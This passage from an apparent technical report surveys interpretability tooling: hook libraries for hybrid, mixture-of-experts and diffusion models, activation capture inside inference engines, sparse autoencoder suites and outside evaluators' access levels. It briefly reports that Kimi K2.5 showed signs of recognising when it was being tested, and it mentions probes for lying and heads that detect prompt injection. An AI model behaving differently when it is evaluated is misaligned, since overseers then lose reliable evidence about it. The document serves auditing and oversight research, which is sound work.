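Until the middle of 2026, `verify_models` skipped state-space models for this reason. According to the June documentation, the suite assumed a transformer's hook names, normalisation and block structure. The maintainers tested Mamba separately and planned to revisit this if hybrid models became a priority or a user asked. By around September they had extended the suite to Mamba-1, Mamba-2 and several hybrids, leaving out only comparisons with the old TransformerLens code, which had never supported these designs. Mamba support is still labelled experimental in the documentation.

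The available hooks mostly read the steps before and after the state calculation. For Mamba-2, TransformerLens can also compute a substitute for the attention pattern. Substituting the first equation into itself repeatedly gives

y_t = Σ_{j≤t} (C_t A_t A_{t−1} ⋯ A_{j+1} B_j) x_j

The expression in brackets measures how strongly token j affects the output at token t. The library can put these values in a table, which researchers can compare with a transformer's attention pattern. The comparison is loose because the values can be negative and don't have to add up to 1, so a method that treats attention as proportions would give misleading results.

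Hybrid models, which mix attention layers with layers of another kind, are now common. Raschka lists 15 recent open-weight designs that combine attention with linear attention or similar layers, including Qwen3.5 and Kimi K3. Seven others use Mamba layers or close relatives, including Nemotron 3 Nano. The Qwen3 family, which Nanda recommends to newcomers, uses ordinary attention, which hook libraries handle well. A team that moves from Qwen3 to Qwen3.5 switches to a hybrid design that these libraries have only recently begun to support.

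Hybrids are harder for hook libraries to support because their layers differ from one another. In OLMo Hybrid, from the Allen Institute for AI, some layers have ordinary attention and others have linear attention, and the two kinds have normalisation in different places. An experiment that reads the attention block in every layer must first check whether each layer has one. TransformerLens also crashed when generating text with newer hybrids such as IBM's Bamba, because it assumed that every model with a state stored it the way Mamba-1 does. The maintainers fixed this in July.

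### Mixture-of-experts routers

In a mixture-of-experts model, many layers replace the single MLP with several, called experts, and a small component called a router chooses which ones to use for each token. If E_i(x) is the output of expert i and g_i its weight, the layer computes

y = Σ g_i E_i(x), summed over the k experts with the highest router scores

Mixture-of-experts models are unusually sensitive to rounding because a router chooses which experts process each token. Suppose the router picks one expert, and the top two score 2.001 and 2.000. An error of 0.002 can reverse their order and send the token through a different set of weights. TransformerLens' *Special Cases* reports tests on Mixtral, an open-weight model of this kind, at 16-bit precision. The errors in its final scores had a standard deviation of about 0.002, which is small but higher than usual. The page recommends leaving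 the weights unsimplified or using higher precision. Wrapping the original code therefore helps more with these models than with ordinary transformers.

Researchers might also want to study the router, for example to see whether harmful requests go to particular experts. Nnterp can load several mixture-of-experts models, but Dumas lists access to the router's scores as future work. In TransformerLens, access depends on the adapter. The Llama 4 adapter has a hook for the router's scores, while the adapter for Qwen3-VL-MoE, a model that also takes images, leaves the router unwrapped and passes the whole mixture-of-experts block to Hugging Face's code. Researchers can use NNsight directly where the router is its own module, but they have to work out what it returns, which can change between library versions. Version 5 of `transformers` altered the format of the scores, and the maintainers of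 TransformerLens had to update their tests.

### Diffusion language models

Most language models generate one token at a time. A diffusion language model starts with masked or random tokens across a stretch of text and refines them over many steps. Its components can be nearly identical to those of a normal transformer. Dream 7B, from a group at the University of Hong Kong, started from the weights of Qwen2.5 and has the same modules in the same places.

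In Qwen2.5, as in ordinary language models, attention lets each token draw only on itself and earlier tokens, but in Dream each token can also draw on later ones. TransformerLens' own attention code assumes that tokens can't draw on later ones, so the Dream adapter uses Hugging Face's code instead. The maintainers also had to add a different procedure for generating text. Nnterp doesn't yet support models in which tokens can draw on later ones.

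Researchers also have to adapt their experiments. In an ordinary model, a layer and a token position specify an activation in the residual stream. In a diffusion model, that activation is recomputed at every refinement step, so researchers also have to choose a step or combine several.

The July change log records successful tests of the full Dream model. The maintainers had tested only a tiny version of LLaDA 2, a family of diffusion models that also use mixtures of experts, because the smallest model in the family has 16 billion weights. A third model, GIDD, produced invalid numbers for some inputs in their standard test set-up. The original code failed the same way without TransformerLens, so the maintainers had no reliable output to compare against.

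## Why are the largest open-weight models harder to inspect?

A team may be unable to use a hook library on a very large model, even if the library supports the model's design. The largest open-weight models have a trillion weights or more. They need a cluster of GPUs and run at a practical speed only in inference engines, which save time in ways that interfere with hooks. Several tools released in 2026 work inside these engines with little slowdown, but each gives access to only some of a model's activations.

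Small models are not always an adequate substitute for large ones. For example, researchers found signs that Kimi K2.5, which has a trillion weights, could recognise when it was being tested, but they did not find such signs in smaller models.

### Memory and storage

A trillion weights stored at two bytes each take up two terabytes, which fills 25 GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Running the model also takes memory for activations and for a cache of the keys and values of earlier tokens. Servers usually hold four or eight GPUs, so a model of this size normally occupies several machines.

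Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is a mixture-of-experts model. NVIDIA's *moonshotai kimi k2 5* gives its size as one trillion weights, of which the model uses 32 billion for each token. This saves computation but not memory, because the next token may need different experts.

Developers can save memory by storing the weights less precisely. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion weights, which would take 3.2 terabytes at two bytes each. According to Hugging Face's *DeepSeek V4 Pro*, the experts use four bits per weight and most of the rest use eight, which brings the total to between 0.8 and 1.6 terabytes. The settings in vLLM's *DeepSeek V4 Pro* split the model across eight GPUs, each of which would need more than 80 gigabytes of memory.

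Saved activations also take up a lot of space. Kimi K2.5 has 61 layers and a residual stream 7,168 numbers wide. Saving one vector per layer at 16-bit precision takes

61 × 7,168 × 2 bytes ≈ 0.87 megabytes per token

A million tokens, or a thousand conversations of a thousand tokens each, take about 870 gigabytes, compared with 18 gigabytes in GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers and a width of 768.

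DeepSeek-V4-Pro has the same depth and width, according to SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard / Model* and Lockwood's *DeepSeek-V4-Pro*. For this model, though, 0.87 megabytes is a minimum, because its "hyper-connections" carry several parallel streams between layers instead of one. Saving every stream would multiply the total.

Many audits need far less storage. A probe that reads one layer at the last token of the prompt uses 14 kilobytes per prompt. Training a sparse autoencoder on that layer can require much more, since the activations for a billion tokens would take up 14 terabytes. The alternative is to keep the model running and compute the activations during training.

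### One model on many GPUs

Inference engines such as vLLM can divide a model in several ways at once. Tensor parallelism cuts each layer into pieces. If there are G GPUs, each holds a share of every MLP's neurons, and the block's output is a sum:

MLP(h) = W₂⁽¹⁾a⁽¹⁾ + W₂⁽²⁾a⁽²⁾ + … + W₂⁽ᴳ⁾a⁽ᴳ⁾ + b₂

Here a⁽ᵍ⁾ contains the neurons on GPU g, and W₂⁽ᵍ⁾ contains the matching columns of W₂. The GPUs exchange their results and add them up, so each ends up with a complete copy of the output but only its own share of the neurons.

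Splitting each MLP's neurons across GPUs would break the three-neuron experiment on Llama-3.1-8B. Each MLP has 14,336 neurons, so with four GPUs, each holds 3,584. Neuron 394 is on the first GPU, neuron 5490 is number 1906 on the second, and neuron 8929 is number 1761 on the third. The original code would crash when it looked for number 5490. Editing only neuron 394 would not crash the code, but if the hook ran on all four GPUs, it would also change neurons 3978, 7562 and 11146.

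Pipeline parallelism puts different layers on different GPUs, often in different machines. An experiment that reads layer 5 and uses the result to change layer 50 may have to send data from one machine to another. With expert parallelism, each GPU holds a few whole experts, and each token is sent to the GPU that holds its assigned expert. To study an expert's neurons, a researcher has to track which tokens were sent to that expert.

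### Many requests in one batch

An inference engine processes tokens from many users in the same forward pass. vLLM puts them in one table with a row for each token. Suppose user A has just sent a five-token prompt while users B and C are each waiting for their next token. A's prompt fills rows 0 to 4, B has row 5 and C has row 6. In the next pass, A also needs only one row, so B moves to row 1 and C to row 2. A hook that kept steering row 5 would miss B, and could alter another user's conversation once new requests filled that row.

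*Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) describes a library for running probes on live traffic that recalculates which token each row holds at every pass. The engine's schedule lists the requests in order and records how many tokens of each the engine has already processed. If a request's rows start at s and the engine has already processed c of its tokens, row s + i holds the request's token c + i.

vLLM's own versions of models can also mislead a hook. In its Llama code, a layer returns two tensors, and the residual stream is their sum. A hook that copies only the first gets the MLP's output. A probe trained on the residual stream would still produce a score from it, but the score would be meaningless. To catch this, Khatri runs tiny models in both vLLM and Hugging Face's code and requires the captured activations to agree to within 0.1%.

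### CUDA Graphs

In ordinary PyTorch, Python code on the CPU launches each GPU operation separately. Generating one token takes a long series of short operations, so the GPU can spend much of its time waiting for the next launch. CUDA Graphs, a feature of NVIDIA's GPU software, removes most of the wait. When vLLM starts, it runs the model on batches of several fixed sizes and records the GPU operations. It then replays the recording for each new batch, with new values in the same memory locations.

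Hooks are Python code, and a replay doesn't run Python, so the hooks record and change nothing, even though the model still answers normally.

vLLM's *CUDA Graphs* describes several modes, which the engine can switch between depending on the batch. The recipe for DeepSeek-V4-Pro uses one that replays graphs only while the model generates text. With that setting, an ordinary hook could capture the whole prompt correctly and then miss the whole answer.

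Researchers can turn CUDA Graphs off and run the model in "eager" mode, but this is slow. In *OrigaMI*, Blum, Silberstein and David (2026) steered one layer of Llama-3.1-8B with older libraries and found that the delay between tokens was 154% higher with NNsight and 443% higher with TransformerLens than with ordinary vLLM. They attribute the slowdown to eager execution, though TransformerLens also lacks vLLM's other optimisations.

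### vLLM-Lens

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI systems, has released vLLM-Lens, a plug-in for vLLM. Its PyPI download page lists Alan Cooney as the developer. Previously, researchers often generated text with vLLM and then loaded the model again in Hugging Face's code to study its activations. With vLLM-Lens, they can do both in one place and probe one request while steering another in the same batch.

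vLLM-Lens's developers compared its speed with that of older tools on OPT-30B, a Meta model from 2022. Each tool completed 1,000 prompts while saving one layer's residual stream for every token. vLLM-Lens was 8.1 times as fast as Hugging Face's code, 10.6 times as fast as NNsight's vLLM version and 44.8 times as fast as TransformerLens. It was about 20% slower than vLLM running without saving activations.

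These figures probably overstate the advantage of vLLM-Lens, because its developers ran the comparison on the same cluster they had used to tune it. In a provisional test, a newer version of NNsight matched vLLM-Lens on one GPU but took 1.9 times as long on four GPUs.

In a second test, the developers used much larger models and ran three lie-detection probes on 371 role-playing examples. The last column of the table shows the time multiplied by the number of GPUs.

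| Model | Weights (billions) | GPUs | Time | GPU-minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 27 | 2 | 1 min 58 s | 4 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 120 | 4 | 1 min 56 s | 8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 671 | 16 | 3 min 22 s | 54 |
| GLM-5 | 745 | 20 | 5 min 43 s | 114 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1,000 | 16 | 4 min 26 s | 71 |

The test took little more than twice as long on Kimi K2.5 as on Gemma, but it used about 18 times as much GPU time. Kimi ran on 16 H100 GPUs, which have less than two terabytes of memory in total, so its trillion weights must have been stored at less than two bytes each. A team with such a cluster can run probes on a model this size quickly, but most academic groups would have to borrow one.

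vLLM-Lens works only with the residual stream. The developers say they will add other features as they need them, but the residual stream was a sensible place to start. Under tensor parallelism, every GPU in a group has the same complete copy of it after each layer, so vLLM-Lens can capture it from just one of them. Neurons and attention heads are scattered across the group, and a tool would have to collect the pieces and put them in order.

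This limits what an auditor can investigate. A probe might show that information about lying is present after layer 40, but the auditor can't use vLLM-Lens to find which attention heads or experts put it there, or to run the three-neuron experiment. Researchers can add hooks by editing the source code, and the download page suggests using a coding agent to do it.

### vLLM Hook

IBM's vLLM Hook reaches further inside the attention blocks, but its first version, from March 2026, was slow. *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference* (Yu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) reports that, with one request arriving per second, users waited at least ten times as long for the first token as with ordinary vLLM, and five to eight times as long for each later token. The plug-in prevented vLLM from replaying graphs, and generation had to stop while each hook copied its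 data to the main processor.

Version 1, released in November, keeps CUDA Graphs on by default. Ko, Fang and colleagues (2026) explain in *vLLM Hook v1* that the plug-in reserves a fixed block of memory for each layer and adds its own operations to the recorded graph, so they run on every replay. They describe the effect on generation speed as small but give no figure.

The fast mode offers three operations: saving the residual stream, saving attention queries and keys, and steering. Researchers can write other hooks, but these run only in eager mode. The plug-in calculates attention patterns afterwards from the saved queries and keys, and only for selected heads.

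One application detects prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text the model reads. It measures how strongly certain attention heads attend to the original instructions, and a low score suggests an attack. For IBM's Granite 3.1 8B, the settings file lists 41 such heads. Someone has to find these heads before the plug-in can monitor them, and Ko and colleagues leave that step to other software. On a trillion-weight model, finding the heads would be much harder than monitoring them.

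vLLM also has a feature of its own for exporting the residual stream. According to IBM's *vLLM.hook*, the project's code repository, it requires loading a second, smaller model, which leaves less memory for users' requests.

### Faster capture

Yu and colleagues built DMI-Lib, a system for capturing much more than the residual stream. It adds a small copying operation to the model at each point where researchers want to record activations. Because this is a GPU operation and not Python code, it can be part of a CUDA Graph. The operation copies the activations to a reserved area of GPU memory, and a separate process moves them to the CPU while the model keeps running. When a model is split across GPUs, each GPU saves and labels its share of the activations, and researchers join the pieces later.

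In tests that processed a fixed set of prompts, DMI-Lib slowed generation by 0.4% to 6.8%, even with seven capture points in every layer. PyTorch's hooks slowed the same work by 34% to 60%. But the largest model tested had 14 billion weights and ran on at most four GPUs, so DMI-Lib's performance on a trillion-weight model split across several machines is unknown. DMI-Lib also can't steer a model, because it only copies activations.

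Hardware limits how fast any software can save a model's activations. If Kimi K2.5 processed 50,000 prompt tokens a second, saving one vector per layer for each token would produce about 44 gigabytes a second, not far below the limit of a single fast connection between a GPU and the main processor. When Yu and colleagues turned on all 325 capture points in a smaller model, including full attention patterns, processing prompts took roughly seven to eight times as long as normal. In one test, saving activations for only some requests cut the slowdown from 692% to 56%. An auditor could accept this sampling when estimating how often something happens, but could easily miss a rare event.

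Blum and colleagues' system, OrigaMI, can both read and steer. A researcher describes an experiment in a short program, and the system builds it into vLLM's recorded graph. Across nine applications and four models, the largest with 123 billion weights, it reduced tokens processed per second by an average of 1.8%. Researchers can switch each application on or off without restarting the model, but they have to define it before the model starts and choose from eight types of location in a layer. Someone also has to place those locations by hand for each new architecture.

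OrigaMI can also save the attention pattern's entries above a threshold τ while still using fast attention methods. Each token's entries add up to 1, so at most 1/τ entries per token can exceed τ. With a threshold of 0.01 and a prompt of 8,000 tokens, OrigaMI saves at most 800,000 of each head's 64 million entries. In a test on Llama-3.1-8B, this increased the delay between tokens by 4.9%, compared with 22.7% for calculating the pattern a second time. This method suits a search for heads that focus strongly on a few tokens, but it would miss a head that spreads its attention thinly over thousands.

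### Analyses that remain impractical

Sparse autoencoders for very large models take a lot of memory to run. If an autoencoder for one layer of Kimi K2.5 had 16 times as many features as the residual stream has dimensions, it would contain 1.6 billion weights and take up 3.3 gigabytes. A set for all 61 layers would take up about 200 gigabytes.

Blum and colleagues measured the effect on a smaller scale. Five autoencoders on Llama-3.1-70B used 11.5 gigabytes on each of four GPUs, and the model could handle about 35 requests at a time instead of 50. In a separate test on four models, five autoencoders increased the delay between tokens by 14% to 43%. Using autoencoders on a few layers is therefore practical, but using them on every layer of a trillion-weight model would take several more GPUs just for storage.

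The logit lens takes less compute. It applies the model's final scoring step to an earlier layer to estimate which token the model would predict at that point. *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models* (Desai, Huang and Zhu, 2026) adapts it to models split across GPUs. The paper's baseline ran the model again for every layer and took 166 seconds to analyse 100 tokens on Llama-3.1-8B. The adapted version saves the activations during a single run, scores them afterwards and takes 4 seconds. The paper also reports results for a 70-billion-weight model, but the caption of the table comparing speeds across models still contains the instruction "Replace dummy values with measured results", so those speeds are not reliable evidence.

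The logit lens often gives poor results at early layers. A trained lens corrects for this with a table of weights fitted to each location, but the number of weights in a full table is the square of the model's width. Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale*, note that until recently nobody had applied trained lenses to models with more than 20 billion weights, apart from a concurrent project that reached 32 billion. With full tables, six lenses per layer on Llama-3.3-70B, plus two more, would need about 32 billion weights.

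The OmniLens method builds each table from two narrow ones and needs only about half a billion weights for all 482 lenses. A trial on Llama-3.1-405B lasted just eight training steps, which shows that the software runs at that size but not whether the lenses would be any good.

Finding circuits is harder still. One basic method is to change the output of one attention head at a time and measure the effect on the model's answer. This takes 144 runs per prompt for GPT-2 Small, which has 144 heads, and 7,808 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which has 128 heads in each of 61 layers. vLLM-Lens also can't change individual heads without new code.

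On small models, researchers avoid most of these runs by using gradients to estimate the effect of every component at once. Computing gradients requires a backward pass through the whole model, but inference engines do only forward passes. The model would have to run in training software, which may not support four-bit weights and needs extra memory to keep each layer's activations until the backward pass reaches that layer. Training a lens avoids this problem because the gradients pass only through the lens and the final scoring step.

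## Which model families come with ready-made interpretability resources?

Anyone can download large sets of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and similar tools for Gemma, Llama and Qwen models. Most other open-weight families have a handful of SAEs, often the work of one person, or none. A hook library can support a new model once somebody writes an adapter, but an SAE works on only one model, and a full set costs more than most academic groups can afford.

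### Why an SAE fits only one model

An SAE takes an activation x from one point in a model and computes

f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc), x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

The entries of f are the features, most of which σ sets to zero, and x̂ is the reconstruction. Training keeps both the error ‖x − x̂‖² and the number of active features low. Each column of W_dec is a direction in that model's activation space. Researchers interpret a feature by reading the texts that activate it most.

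A sparse autoencoder (SAE) trained on one model won't run on another whose activations have a different length. Even if the lengths match, its features would lose their meanings, because there is no reason to expect two models that began training from different random weights to store a concept in the same direction. Representations also change from layer to layer, so a full set has separate SAEs for each layer.

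Fine-tuned versions of a model are a partial exception, because they start from the same weights. In *Llama Scope*, He, Shu and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on the base version of Llama-3.1-8B and then tested them on the chat version. Replacing the activations at layer 15 with one SAE's reconstructions raised the model's loss by 0.162 in the base version and by 0.090 in the chat version. They caution that the increase may be smaller in the chat version only because chat tasks are less sensitive to errors. An SAE could also do well on average loss and still lack a feature for something fine-tuning introduced, such as a hidden trigger, which may be what an auditor wants to find.

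### What a full set costs

Gemma 2 2B, the smallest model in Google's Gemma 2 family, has 26 layers and a residual stream 2,304 numbers wide. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, trained SAEs at three sites in each layer: the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream. The narrowest SAEs have 16,384 features. Ignoring a few small terms, the number of weights is

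2 × 2,304 × 16,384 ≈ 75 million per SAE

26 × 3 × 75.5 million ≈ 5.9 billion for all 78

The model itself has only 2.6 billion. (The total is approximate, because the attention SAEs read a vector of a slightly different length.)

A single SAE of this size takes little compute to train. Gemma Scope trained each of its narrowest SAEs on four billion tokens. Running the model on that much text takes about 2 × 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations, and training the SAE adds about a tenth as much. A GPU that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would finish both in about 16 hours.

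The full release required far more computing resources. It includes SAEs with up to a million features and several versions of each SAE with different numbers of active features, and it covers two larger models. Lieberum and colleagues released more than 2,000 SAEs. They used over 20% as much computing power as it took to train GPT-3 and saved about 20 pebibytes of activations to disk. They estimate that storing activations for 10 to 100 days usually costs at most a tenth as much as computing them once more.

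Gemma Scope 2, for the Gemma 3 models, was even larger. Google DeepMind's release announcement, *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), reports about 110 petabytes of stored data, roughly five times as much as before, and more than a trillion trained weights.

### Coverage by family

Google paid for both Gemma suites, and *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes the second. Alibaba produced two suites for its Qwen models: *Qwen-Scope* (2026), from the Qwen team, and a set for the chat versions, described in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The suites for Meta's Llama models come from outside groups, mainly Fudan University in Shanghai and Goodfire, an interpretability company. Goodfire also trained SAEs for DeepSeek R1, described in *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model*.

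| Models | SAE coverage | Made by |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 (2B, 9B, 27B) | Three sites in every layer of the 2B and 9B models; three layers of the 27B | Google DeepMind |
| Gemma 3 (270M, 1B, 4B, 12B, 27B) | Three sites in every layer, for base and chat versions | Google DeepMind |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Three sites in every layer | Fudan University and partners |
| Llama 3.3 70B | One layer (50) | Goodfire |
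| Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 (seven models, 1.7B to 35B) | Residual stream in every layer; all but one are base versions | Alibaba |
| Qwen3 chat versions (1.7B, 4B, 8B) | Three sites in every layer of the two smaller models; residual stream in layers 0–8 of the 8B | Alibaba |
| DeepSeek R1 (671B) | Two SAEs, at layer 37 | Goodfire |
| GPT-OSS, Olmo 3, Gemma 4 | Separate SAEs rather than an official suite | Mostly individual researchers |

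He, Wang and colleagues trained their Qwen3 SAEs on 14 GPUs. They announced the set in June 2026 and said they would release the files in the coming months.

The largest model in the table with SAEs for every layer has 35 billion weights, and larger models have SAEs for only one layer. One likely reason is the size of a full set. For Qwen3.5-27B, which has 64 layers, *Qwen-Scope* uses SAEs with about 80,000 features on a residual stream 5,120 numbers wide. A set covering every layer has about 54 billion weights, twice as many as the model, and Alibaba trained two such sets. Goodfire needed its own inference engine to train its pair of SAEs for DeepSeek R1. Because few outsiders can run R1, Goodfire also published a database of the texts that activate each feature most.

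Many of the newest SAEs come from individuals. Neuronpedia, a website for browsing features, lists SAEs by David Chanin for Gemma 4, Qwen3.5 and the 7B version of Olmo 3, by Bartosz Cywinski for Olmo 3 32B, and by Andy Arditi for GPT-OSS. This fits the arithmetic above, since one person can afford to train an SAE for one layer of a small model but not a suite.

No interpretability suite comparable to Gemma's appears to exist for several of the leading open-weight families of late 2026, including DeepSeek V4, Kimi, GLM-5, MiniMax and Nemotron 3, though someone may have uploaded an SAE for one of them without much publicity.

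A substitute model's name can make it seem closer to the real model than it is. Fudan's *Llama Scope R1*, for example, covers DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a small Llama model that DeepSeek trained on R1's answers. The features in *Llama Scope R1* describe this small model, not R1 itself, which has about 80 times as many weights.

Auditors should also check whether features have been removed from an SAE. Goodfire reported removing about 30% of the features from its Llama 3.1 8B SAE and 3.5% from its Llama 3.3 70B SAE. Some had never activated, but it removed others because they represented harmful content, mostly graphic descriptions of crime. An auditor looking for such content would want those features.

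### Transcoders and circuit-tracer

An SAE shows which features are active at one point but not how they produce an answer. Researchers can use transcoders to study that. A transcoder reads an MLP's input and predicts its output through a sparse layer of features, so researchers can substitute it for the MLP. If the attention patterns and normalisation stay fixed, the input to each transcoder feature is a sum of contributions from earlier features and the prompt. Software can then calculate each contribution exactly and draw them all as a graph.

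With support from Anthropic's fellowship programme, Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) built *circuit-tracer*, an open-source library that does this. In one test they asked Gemma 2 2B for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph included features for Texas between "Dallas" and "Austin". When they reversed the Texas features and strengthened features for California, the most likely answer changed from Austin (44%) to Sacramento (30%). But the graphs don't explain why the model attends to one token rather than another, and whatever the transcoders fail to reproduce appears as unexplained "error" nodes.

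Circuit-tracer can load any language model on Hugging Face through NNsight, but it needs a transcoder for every MLP in the model. In 2025, these were available for Gemma 2 2B, a one-billion-parameter Llama model, and Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Fudan's Llama suite also includes transcoders, and Gemma Scope 2 added them for every layer of Gemma 3. For a model outside these three families, a researcher would have to train a full set of transcoders first.

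A variant called a cross-layer transcoder gives simpler graphs but needs more memory and compute. Each of its features reads from one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later layer. A model with 26 layers therefore needs 351 decoder tables (26 + 25 + … + 1) instead of 26. McDougall and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders only for the two smallest Gemma 3 models.

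### Tools that describe activations in words

A newer kind of tool turns an activation directly into a sentence. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* describes a method that trains a language model to explain its own activations. One part writes a description of the activation, and a second part tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone. If the rebuilt activation is close to the original, the description must have captured much of the information, though some of its statements may still be false.

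Anthropic developed the method on Claude but released the code, and Hugging Face's *NLA Models* lists trained versions for Llama, Gemma and Qwen, the same three families that have SAE suites. Each version works on one layer and is far larger than a typical SAE. For layer 53 of Llama 3.3 70B, the two parts have 71 and 47 billion weights, together more than the model itself has. For layer 41 of Gemma 3 27B, they have 27 and 19 billion.

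### Training data and checkpoints

Researchers who want to know why a model behaves as it does may also need its training data. Meta, Google and Alibaba publish weights but keep most of the data private. Alibaba trained the *Qwen-Scope* SAEs on in-house data, so outsiders can use them but can't reproduce them exactly. Olmo, from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), comes with its training data, code, evaluations and checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training).

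Goodfire used all this in a 2026 study of preference training, which Ai2 described in September. In this late stage of training, a model learns from pairs of responses, one marked as preferred and the other as rejected. Developers use it to make models more helpful or safer, but training on hundreds of thousands of pairs can also produce behaviours that nobody intended. Goodfire developed predictive data debugging, a method that examines the pairs before a full training run and estimates which behaviours the run will strengthen or weaken. Because Ai2's whole process is reproducible, the researchers could change one part of it and compare the result with the official checkpoints.

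Preference training had improved Olmo's general abilities but also made it more likely to comply with harmful requests, such as requests for dangerous instructions presented as part of a story. Goodfire traced part of the change to preference pairs in which the preferred response complied and the rejected one did not. It identified individual examples, altered the training data and tested whether Olmo became safer without losing its other gains.

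The method also found a change that evaluators would not have thought to test for. After preference training, Olmo was more willing to write fan fiction in which characters relax in a pond, pass gas and kill the fish. This change is harmless, but the same search could find harmful ones.

Ai2 has an interest in promoting its own openness, and its account doesn't establish how well the method would work on a much larger model. But nobody outside Meta could repeat the study on Llama, because it requires the individual preference pairs. SAEs can't make up for this missing data. They might reveal a feature for complying with fictional requests, but they can't show which examples created it.

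On 30 November 2026, Ai2 released Olmicro, a family of five models with 275 million to 2.7 billion weights that share a design and training recipe. The release includes checkpoints, code and logs so that researchers can follow how abilities develop. Ai2 presents the models as an update to Pythia, a similar family from 2023, although Olmicro models are hybrids and Pythia models are not.

### Do these resources attract research?

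Google DeepMind says the first Gemma Scope enabled research on hallucinations, hidden knowledge in models, and safer training. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) used the second Gemma Scope suite to study fine-tuning. Neuronpedia added Goodfire's SAE for Llama 3.3 70B "by popular demand", in time for researchers to answer reviewers at a major conference.

These examples show that researchers use the resources, but not that the resources increased the number of studies. The same teams might have studied Gemma anyway, or trained a small SAE themselves. The *Modelpedia* catalogue can't show whether the resources had this effect, because its latest papers went to reviewers only weeks after Gemma Scope came out in August 2024.

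Gemma 3 offers a better test because Google released the models in March 2025 and the SAEs in December. Nobody appears to have counted interpretability papers on Gemma 3 before and after December and compared the trend with that of Qwen3, which had no official suite until May 2026.

### How much does an auditor lose without SAEs?

An auditor may not need SAEs if they do little for practical tasks. Researchers disagree about how useful SAEs are even for steering, one of their most common uses. He, Wang and colleagues cite two papers from 2025 on this question. *AxBench*, by Wu and colleagues, found that even simple baselines outperform SAEs, while Arad and colleagues replied that SAEs are good for steering if researchers select the right features.

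The Qwen3 experiment by He, Wang and colleagues doesn't resolve the disagreement. When they strengthened one "refusal" feature in Qwen3-4B, the model's refusals on one test rose from 68.5% to 95% for unsafe prompts, but also from 3.2% to 51.6% for safe ones. This counts as a success because they wanted the model to refuse everything, but a company couldn't use such a blunt control in a product. They also compared the feature only with a random one, not with a simpler steering method.

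It is hard even to tell whether an SAE is good. Researchers often score features by having a language model describe what activates each one, then use the description to predict which other texts will activate it. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that features from a transformer with random weights can score well too. Such a transformer has learned nothing, so these features probably reflect patterns in the text. Barez and colleagues add that some features never activate, some split or absorb others, and two SAEs trained from different random starting points can learn different features.

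SAEs also miss part of the activations they are supposed to describe. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested 44 published SAEs. One for layer 6 of Gemma 2 2B, with about 38 features active at a time, failed to reproduce 23% of the variation in the activations. A version with about 76 active features still missed 19%. An auditor who searches the features won't find information that is only in the missing part.

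The makers of these tools have also become more cautious. McDougall and colleagues say they are less excited than before about research into new SAE designs, though they are still interested in using SAEs to debug strange behaviour. They also say that finding practical tasks for comparing SAEs with simple baselines is an open problem.

The Qwen team is more optimistic, and reports that SAEs are useful for steering, classifying toxic text and training. In one case, a Qwen3 model answered an English prompt partly in Chinese. The team ranked the active features, found one for Chinese and suppressed it, and the model then answered in English. The SAE helped the developers correct the problem, which they could already see in the output. They also used similar features during training to make language mixing less common.

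How much an auditor loses without ready-made tools therefore depends on the question. An auditor who wants to know whether a model is lying can fit a probe, which for Gemma 2 2B needs about 2,300 weights, compared with 75 million for an SAE. Probes also work on families with no ready-made tools, as the lie-detection tests on Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5 showed. But a probe can only look for a property that somebody has thought of. SAEs and activation describers are more useful when the auditor doesn't know what to look for, but for most of the largest open-weight models, the auditor would have to train them first.

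## Who can examine the internals of closed models?

To look inside a closed model, a team needs the developer's permission as well as the hardware and tools it would need for an open-weight model. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their leading models on their own servers, where their researchers can attach hooks, fit probes and train sparse autoencoders.

During 2026 these companies began giving outsiders much more access, including to unreleased models, training records and some staff. Most of this new access is to text and documents. The clearest exception is Goodfire's agreement to analyse the internals of OpenAI's models.

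### Three levels of access

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) defines three access levels for outside evaluators. Each level combines access to the model, information about it and time to work, and includes everything in the row above it in the table.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
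| AL1 | Text, including the model's raw reasoning; checkpoints from training; a version that doesn't refuse harmful requests; the option of turning safety filters off | System prompt, sensitive topics in the training data, safeguards and their performance, brief statements about the developer's own tests | At least 20 business days |
| AL2 | Custom fine-tuning, control over how the model picks each token, probabilities of output tokens, the filters' responses | Tool settings and a detailed description of the developer's test methods | At least 20 business days |
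| AL3 | All activations and gradients, fine-tuning towards any goal the evaluator can write as a formula, direct access to the filters | Breakdown of the training data, full internal reports and transcripts | More than 20 business days |

The levels roughly match black-box, grey-box and white-box access, except that Charnock and colleagues count reading some activations as grey-box access but leave it out of AL2. An evaluator at AL2 could retrain the model on dangerous material and still be unable to run a simple probe, because probes need activations.

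A January 2026 paper found that outside evaluators had not yet piloted white-box access on closed models. All the evidence that such access is useful came from open-weight models. The paper relied on public documents, so it could have missed a confidential arrangement.

Many evaluators had less access than AL1. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in 2025, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had access for less than a week, compared with the four weeks in the table. Charnock and colleagues think developers could already offer AL2 without much security risk, and they describe AL3 as experimental.

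### Governments, evaluators and the public

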